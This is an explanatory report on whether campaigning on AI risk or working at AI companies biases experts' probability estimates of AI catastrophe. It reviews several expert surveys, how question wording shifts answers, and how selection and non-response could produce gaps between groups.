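# Does campaigning on AI risk, or building AI, bias experts' estimates of AI catastrophe?

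## What would it mean for an estimate of AI catastrophe to be biased?

Some of the people who study and build artificial intelligence think it could cause a disaster as large as human extinction, and many of them give a probability for that outcome, informally called p(doom), or "probability of doom". Their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the company AMI Labs, thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many who offer these estimates also campaign on AI risk, build AI for a living, or do both, and critics suspect that those roles influence the estimates.

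That suspicion reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" in his reply, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced.

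These statements differ in the events and dates they cover. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, yet Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction by 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes far less severe than extinction. Some people use "doom" to mean the death of everyone, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. A p(doom) is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it names the event and the date. Here, "AI catastrophe" means a disaster caused by AI on whatever scale the speaker or survey defines.

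Many people read Hubinger's post as advertising. It came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end human history. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a non-commercial version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They suspect that a high p(doom) has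 become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause.

Other critics think the people who build AI publicly understate its risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, said in July 2025 that many people in big companies "are downplaying the risk publicly" (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). Coxon made the same complaint about executives, saying they soften their words for the press and admit to fear in private.

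Working at an AI company could bias an estimate of catastrophe in either direction. Critics can dismiss a builder's estimate of 20% as advertising and an estimate of 1% as an attempt to protect the business. Unless they say in advance which direction they expect, no estimate could count against their claim that the job biases builders.

### Campaigners, builders and the overlap between them

Here, a campaigner is anyone who publicly argues for more or less concern about AI risk. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prolific critic of the industry, is a campaigner, as is Coxon. Two days after the resignation, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), in which he told readers not to worry about that scenario. A builder is anyone who works for, or takes money from, an organisation that develops advanced AI.

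Many people both build AI and campaign on its risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), saved on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, has 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Coxon and Hubinger are both on it.

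Any study that compares campaigners with builders has to decide how to classify these people. The 267 of the 1,134 signatories who withheld their names are doubtful cases of public campaigning. The statement is less useful as evidence of what the signatories believe, because it gives no probability and does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause. The statement also does not show what colleagues who declined to sign believe.

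In this report, an estimate of AI catastrophe is biased if something other than evidence systematically shifts it away from what the person's evidence supports. Both high and low estimates can be unbiased, even if they differ by a factor of a hundred, because people may have seen different evidence.

### Four ways a gap can arise

Suppose a survey found that experts who campaign for more concern about AI gave a 20% chance of catastrophe on average, while other experts gave 5%. At least four processes could produce that difference, and they have very different implications.

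The simplest explanation for a gap between campaigners' estimates and other experts' is a selection effect, in which people who already thought the danger was large took up campaigning, and campaigning didn't change their estimates. For example, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) documents that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. It would be evidence for selection if campaigners' estimates already differed from other experts' before they began to campaign.

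The groups may also know different things. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months ahead. If that explains the gap in the groups' estimates, the gap should narrow once outsiders get the same information.

Self-persuasion occurs when arguing for a position makes a person believe it more firmly. If people's estimates rose after they were randomly assigned to argue for high risk, and they received no new evidence, that would indicate self-persuasion.

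Finally, estimates may be biased by strategic reporting, when people state a number they don't believe because of its effect on an audience or an employer. Someone doing this would give different numbers in public and under guaranteed anonymity. Coxon alleges that executives do this, but one former employee's testimony cannot establish how common it is.

Only self-persuasion and strategic reporting are distortions. The former corrupts the belief and the latter the report of it. Under selection or different knowledge, every individual estimate may be as good as that person's evidence allows. (Narayanan and Kapoor do speak of "selection bias", but that phrase describes a sample. It matters a great deal to anyone who treats the campaigners' average as the view of the whole field.)

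Casual observation rarely separates the four explanations. After Coxon's resignation, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Even if he is right, the reason could be that senior people see more, that worried people joined early and rose, that senior people have spent longer talking themselves into worry, or that they own more shares.

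### Why nobody can simply check the numbers

In most fields, the quickest way to settle such doubts is to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about two should occur. If eight occur, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. The test is crude with so few events, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see none of the 20 happen about one time in eight. It becomes more precise with more forecasts.

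We cannot check estimates of human extinction against a record of outcomes, because extinction has not happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did. Even ten years of survival would be surprisingly weak evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. They give survival a probability of 90% and 99% respectively, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

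Narayanan and Kapoor build a broader objection on this difficulty. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Another is to derive the figure from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI development and the politics around it. The third is to rely on personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions, but they argue that skill at forecasting elections need not carry over to an event so unlike an election. They conclude that forecasters here have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

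They add a thought experiment about rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates every rarer danger. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the scores to show with 95% confidence which forecaster is better. Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still far too many to be practical. Either way, a forecaster could habitually exaggerate very small risks and still have an excellent record.

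The usual reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on estimates. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much. Their statement is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. A government that regulates AI, or declines to, is acting on some view of the odds, and a stated view is easier to criticise and revise. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it began. This is a fair case for explicit numbers in general, but it is weaker for extinction, because those forecasts can't be checked against an outcome as the invasion forecasts could.

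Hickman seems right that decisions need estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor also seem right that these estimates have little support. Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, arguing that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but that a single probability hides how much the experts don't know. Lohn would have experts divide their confidence between catastrophe, no catastrophe and "don't know". An expert who assigns these 25%, 75% and 0% has a 25% probability of catastrophe. An expert who assigns them 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% also has a 25% probability by Lohn's arithmetic. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell the two experts apart.

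If the evidence does not fix a number, nobody can measure bias as the distance between an expert's estimate and the correct one. We can still ask whether the same person with the same evidence would give a different estimate if they weren't campaigning on AI risk or building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons to expect inflated estimates and deliberately set aside reasons to expect the reverse, because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. Their argument is about who must justify their position, so it does not establish whether the estimates are too high or too low.

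### Motive and error

Much of the public dispute has been about motive. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Alexander argues that the hype theory fails because the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and because experts with no such ties are just as worried (a claim about surveys that needs checking separately). The early warnings are decent evidence that share prices did not create the belief, but they are not evidence that it is true, since people can be sincerely wrong for a long time.

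An expert's motive to warn of catastrophe also doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Serazio, who thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch, also says that the risks can be real. If Hubinger would have said "more than 10%" whatever the evidence, his saying so would carry no information. A listener should then return to the estimate they held before hearing it, whether that was 1% or 30%, but would have no reason to go lower.

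Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Inferring this from the job alone assumes what needs to be shown. Ball also says that most of their predictions have been wrong, which is a stronger complaint because anyone can check the predictions against what happened.

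## Do campaigners and builders give different estimates from other experts?

Surveys show that people who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their median was 5% for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

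The summit attendees' estimate of catastrophe was five times as high as the other group's, but some of that gap could come from differences in the questions. The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, and the summit's question did not mention AI. One attendee explained that most of their probability came from indirect effects, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

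### The main surveys side by side

AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent a more direct question about extinction, chosen at random from a set of three.

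More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

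| Survey | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines surpass humans at every task | None | 5% | 9% |
| Same survey | 1,321 of them | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16% |
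| Same survey | 661 of them | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 19% |
| Same survey | 655 of them | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
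| LEAP Wave 9, May to June 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts on the panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% | – |
| Same survey, rapid progress | AI experts on the panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 10% | – |

(The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives medians only.)

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that a median of 5% means at least half of researchers put the chance of disaster at 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

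The means are higher than the medians because a minority of people give very large numbers. At the summit, nine of the 59 respondents put the chance at 70% or above, and their answers account for more than ten of the 34 percentage points in the mean. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the summit's median of 25% does not represent a consensus among AI safety leaders.

The events in the table also overlap only partly. A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the summit's question but not under LEAP's. An AI-designed pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would count under LEAP's question, but not under the summit's if humanity recovered.

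The panel's overall probability of catastrophe can't be worked out by weighting LEAP's two medians with the figures in the panel's launch post. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, but the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who is certain that AI in 2030 will fall halfway between two scenarios might expect the panel to split evenly between them, but that split wouldn't be the probability of either one. The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed out the error.

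### What researchers worry about most

A survey by University College London appears to contradict all of this. The team asked over 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk, which left it outside the ten most common answers, and says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about it.

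That conclusion doesn't follow from the result. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction may still name disinformation, because it is already happening. If all 4,000 researchers answered this way, none would name extinction, although their median probability for it would be 10%. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance might name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad.

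Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were more concerned about other scenarios than about misaligned AI, but still thought extinction was possible. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" ranked seventh. Respondents still gave a median probability of 5% to outcomes as bad as extinction. The UCL result is therefore good evidence that extinction is seldom at the front of researchers' minds, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

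The UCL team avoided probabilities because a single number can hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. That is a fair criticism of p(doom) surveys, and close to Lohn's complaint that experts need a way to answer "don't know". But an open question about worries can't replace those surveys, because it gives no estimate.

The same caution applies to surveys about the pace of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported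 it. These results do not establish that fear of catastrophe is growing, since the surveys asked different questions and a researcher can want a slowdown because of unemployment, surveillance or cheating in schools while thinking the idea of extinction is absurd.

In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This percentage doesn't measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, since one respondent may call a 2% risk plausible and another may reserve the word for risks of at least 30%.

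### People who work on AI risk

The best way to compare groups is to ask them the same question at the same time, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did in 2012 and 2013. They used almost the same five outcomes that AI Impacts later used, and asked how likely the worst, "existential catastrophe", would be if human-level machine intelligence came to exist. The average answer was 24% among attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across the board) and 8% among respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI averaged 18%, and members of the Greek association for AI averaged 6%.

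A threefold gap in estimates of catastrophe between enthusiasts for general AI and the most-cited researchers already existed a decade before AI risk became a mass campaign. The exact ratio is unreliable because the groups were small, with 72 conference attendees and 29 highly cited authors. The attendees also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% compared with 20%. People drawn to general AI may expect it to be enormously powerful and therefore put more probability on both extremes. That explanation fits these results better than the idea that gloomy people join gloomy communities.

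Later surveys of safety specialists also produced high estimates. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports the answers of 44 people working on long-term risks from AI. Their median estimate was 20% that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% that this will happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question had a deadline, and both included futures in which everyone survives but humanity falls far short of its potential, so the difference between this 30% and the summit's 25% does not show that specialists have become slightly less worried.

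The AI Impacts survey has a more useful comparison, because everyone in it answered the same question in the same month. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave a higher probability to extremely bad outcomes. This suggests that the gap exists within the research community, as well as between researchers and a network of risk specialists. The finding doesn't show whether thinking about the risks raised people's estimates or whether worried people spent more time thinking about them. Also, people who have thought a lot about AI risks have not necessarily campaigned on them.

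Seniority also had little effect on the estimates in AI Impacts' survey of published authors. This doesn't support Samuel Marks's claim that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried, although Marks was talking about people inside AI companies.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and campaigners published two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023 from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The results are evidence against the idea that publicity alone pushed the whole field's estimates up, though they show little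 about how campaigning affects the campaigners themselves.

The AI Impacts answers date from October 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then. Researchers' views may have changed too. This weakens the comparison with the 2026 summit, because some of the difference could come from a change over time that affected both groups.

### People who build AI

Builders are harder to study, because most surveys of AI researchers combine results for academics and company staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) directly compares the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy staff. Only 32 of the 408 differences between pairs of groups were statistically significant.

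Even if the groups held identical views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The panel found about a dozen more than that. The excess could also be chance, because the same people answered many of the questions and the comparisons therefore aren't independent. Either way, there is little sign that people in the AI industry expect a very different future from economists or policy staff.

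A difference that fails a significance test may still be real. If two groups have 75 members each, and about half of each group thinks some event is likely, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 16 percentage points, so a true gap of ten points would usually go undetected. LEAP's result rules out large and consistent differences between the professions, but there could still be moderate ones that it didn't detect.

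The more serious limitation is that all 408 comparisons were about AI progress, not catastrophe. Expectations about progress do affect estimates of catastrophe. In Wave 9, the median expert's probability that AI would kill over 10% of people by 2030 was 1% in the rapid future, compared with 0.08% in the slow one. For both 2050 and 2100, the probability was five times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one. If industry staff and economists expect similar progress, they agree about one of the main influences on these estimates. They could still disagree about whether companies can control the systems they build, or whether governments would step in after a smaller disaster. Wave 9's forecasters were split on whether governments would step in, and some expected early warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could reach 10% of the population.

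Wave 9's questions do concern catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a single median for all the experts together, so it doesn't show whether builders differ from everyone else. A median of 10% under rapid progress is consistent with industry staff and economists both giving 10%, or with one group giving 3% and the other 20%.

There is one small sign that builders' opinions lean towards their employers' interests. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in that question, but the gap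 between industry staff and the public was only five points. The question is also about what companies should be allowed to do, so an employee can favour looser copyright rules and still give an honest estimate of the chance of extinction.

### How far wording alone moves the answers

Researchers randomly assigned the direct extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey, so any large difference between the answers should come from the wording and not from the people. The median estimate was 5% among respondents asked whether AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 10% among those asked whether human inability to control AI would cause it.

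Those answers are inconsistent. Every case in which humans lose control of AI and die as a result is also a case in which AI advances cause extinction, so the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. A likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" led respondents to imagine a story, and vivid stories make events seem more likely.

The effect is smaller than the doubled median suggests. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave the broader event at least a 10% chance, while 51% gave the narrower one at least a 10% chance. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median, because it moved the share answering 10% or more from just under half to just over half.

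The format of a question also affects the estimates. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one a mean of 9%. People from the same pool gave means between 14% and 19% when asked directly about extinction. The direct questions didn't require them to leave room for the good and middling outcomes.

Critics say the survey's wording pushes answers up. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that AI Impacts' questions promote the idea of an existential threat. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer. The survey can't settle his first objection, because every version of the question mentioned extinction, if only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. To test it, someone would have to ask a random half of the respondents to describe the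 worst outcomes in their own words before giving any probabilities.

The largest recorded effect of how the question is asked comes from people without expertise in AI. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and were far lower when respondents first saw the odds of some other rare events. Those odds show respondents that they can give an answer as low as one in a million, whereas with only an empty percentage box they may never consider going below 1%.

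Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers from swings of that size. They note that respondents who had thought most about AI risks, and so had the most practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody in their survey saw a list of example odds, so the size of the effect on experts is unknown.

The wording of a question affects the dates AI researchers predict. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when machines would reach a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. In 2023, respondents also put a 50% chance on machines surpassing humans at every task by 2047, but on machines surpassing them in every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is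 roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to defend. Moving the predicted arrival of such machines by several decades also changes how much time is left for a catastrophe before 2100.

### The gaps that survive

The gap between specialists in AI risk and other AI researchers is probably real despite these problems. At least three-quarters of the summit's respondents gave 14% or more, while only 41% to 51% of researchers gave 10% or more on AI Impacts' direct extinction questions. Randomly varying the wording changed that share by at most ten points, much less than the difference between the two groups. Müller and Bostrom also found a gap when both groups answered the same question, and AI Impacts found one in the same direction among its own respondents.

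The size of the difference is much less certain. The summit's median of 25% is five times AI Impacts' 5%, but that ratio is probably too large, because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment and was asked more than two years later. Expectations about AI progress may explain some of the remaining difference. The summit's median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2033. LEAP's rapid-progress scenario may be a fairer comparison for people who expect that, and its median is 10%, compared with the summit's 25%. However, LEAP's scenario assumes this progress by 2030, which is sooner than most of the summit's attendees expected.

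Differences over when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement within the summit group. Attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected arrival date and estimated risk was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of campaigning. The surveys group people by conference, profession or publication record, so a safety researcher who never speaks in public is counted with one who regularly lobbies governments. The surveys also have no separate group for people who campaign for less concern. Adding people such as Yann LeCun, who has publicly played down the chance of doom, to a sample of campaigners would lower its median estimate. To compare campaigners with other experts, a survey would need to ask respondents which side they argue for and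 how often.

LEAP found that builders broadly agree with other professions about AI progress, but these surveys don't separately report AI company employees' estimates of catastrophe. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade and the warnings of other employees come from people who chose to speak, and their colleagues' estimates are unknown.

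## Can the gap arise without anyone's judgement being distorted?

Selection alone can open a wide gap between the risk estimates of AI safety specialists and those of other AI researchers. Suppose AI researchers each estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, and the more worried ones are more likely to take up safety work. The safety specialists would then tend to give higher estimates than the other researchers, even if the work didn't change anyone's estimate.

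| Estimate | Researchers | Share who take up safety work | Number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 2% | 9 |
| 5% | 350 | 6% | 21 |
| 20% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |

The median estimate is 5% among all 1,000 researchers and 20% among the 80 who take up safety work. The means are 7.7% and 21.4%. A survey comparing the two groups would show a fourfold gap in medians, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind, learned anything or given a false answer.

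The result depends on how steeply the joining rate rises with worry. In this example, the most worried researchers are 20 times as likely to join as the least worried. With rates of 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, the median among those who joined would stay at 5%. Selection can therefore explain a gap like that between the summit's 25% and the researchers' 5% only if worry strongly influences who joins. That seems likely for a job whose purpose is to prevent the catastrophe, but the surveys don't measure that influence.

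Selection also leaves many worried people outside the safety field. In the example, 150 researchers who estimate 20% or more never take up safety work, three times as many as those who do. Real researchers fit this pattern in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

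### Who becomes a builder

The same process can lower builders' estimates. Suppose AI companies offer jobs to 200 of the 1,000 researchers without regard to their views. Of these, 90 estimate 1%, 70 estimate 5%, 30 estimate 20% and 10 estimate 50%, so the median is 5%. If all 10 who estimate 50% and 20 of the 30 who estimate 20% decline, the median among the 170 who accept is 1%. Resignations like Jacob Coxon's have a similar effect, because they remove a worried person from the builders and often add one to the campaigners.

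Other people join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer. If 30 more researchers who estimate 20% joined for that reason, the builders' median would return to 5%, the same as the whole field's, even though worry had kept some people out and led others to join.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that career selection could make AI researchers' estimates too low. Nate Soares is a prominent campaigner who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so the suggestion suits his case, but the mechanism is plausible. The best available comparison, by Grace and colleagues, shows no sign of it. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% among both authors in industry and authors in academia. However, "industry" covers far more than the few companies building the most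 advanced systems, and the medians could also be equal if worried people who refuse industry jobs were offset by worried people who take them.

### Who gets invited

Surveys can also introduce selection through the people they invite. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people they could match across two surveys was between 40% and 60% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers almost the same question, without that assumption, and got a median of 5%. The added assumption and the two years between the surveys may account for some of the difference, but people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not a random sample.

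The Summit on Existential Security selected its participants more deliberately. The event is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to Labenz and Thomson (2023), in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers chose some of that year's guests for their work and their likely usefulness to other attendees, and about 25 others recommended people from their own networks. The organisers said they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work.

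They did not explain in the published 2026 results how they had chosen that year's guests, but they warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that existential risks deserve dedicated attention. The results also cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly.

One commenter on those results described an echo chamber in which the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, had them read memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and presented the answers as the views of AI safety's leaders. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

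An organiser accepted that the guests shared a broad outlook, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them, and attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent. The disputed memos also argued for more work on people using AI to seize power, so they are more relevant to the survey's questions about priorities than to its question about extinction. The complaint about invitations is more damaging, because if believing the risk is high helps someone get invited, the median of 25% partly reflects how guests were chosen.

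### Who answers

A survey with a well-chosen list of invitees can still give a misleading result if the people who reply hold systematically different views from those who don't (non-response bias). Response rates differed greatly between the four groups that Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
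|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 65% | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Greek association for AI | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates. This could be non-response bias, but a strong interest in general AI could also explain both the eagerness to reply and the high estimates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so people in those groups also knew who was asking. A follow-up to some of the non-respondents brought only three more replies, too few to show what the others thought.

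Grace and colleagues' survey raises the same problem on a larger scale. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this rate as normal for such a large survey of specialists, and notes that the University College London survey of AI researchers' worries had a response rate of 4%. A survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased, so the team's measures against bias matter more.

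The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The researchers paid each respondent $50, after finding in a pilot that payment brought in substantially more replies, and sent at least four reminders. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey would ask about risk, because the emails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys that had asked about extinction.

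Of the respondents who answered anything at all, about 95% got to the end, and the average question drew an answer from 96% of the people who saw it. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the people missing at both stages had all been the least concerned.

Some people may have left as soon as they saw what the survey was about. Roughly 15% of those who looked at the questions, or about 500 people, left without answering any. They could see three pages at most, and only the third mentioned extinction. Another 15,000 or so never looked at a question, so irritation at the extinction questions can explain only a small part of the non-response.

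AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part. But respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. This is strong evidence against the claim that committed safety researchers produced the headline figure.

The survey doesn't show what the 15,000 researchers who didn't respond believe. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 responders and 589 non-responders, and found that industry staff were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They could correct for that, but two people with the same job and the same number of citations can still differ about extinction. If 20% of the non-responders would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of the responders, the figure for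 everyone invited would be about 23%.

AI Impacts has asked non-respondents why they declined, but in 2024 only 12 people explained. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands are too few to show whether non-respondents hold different views. A better test, which AI Impacts suggests, would be to offer some invitees much more than $50 and see whether the extra people who reply give different answers.

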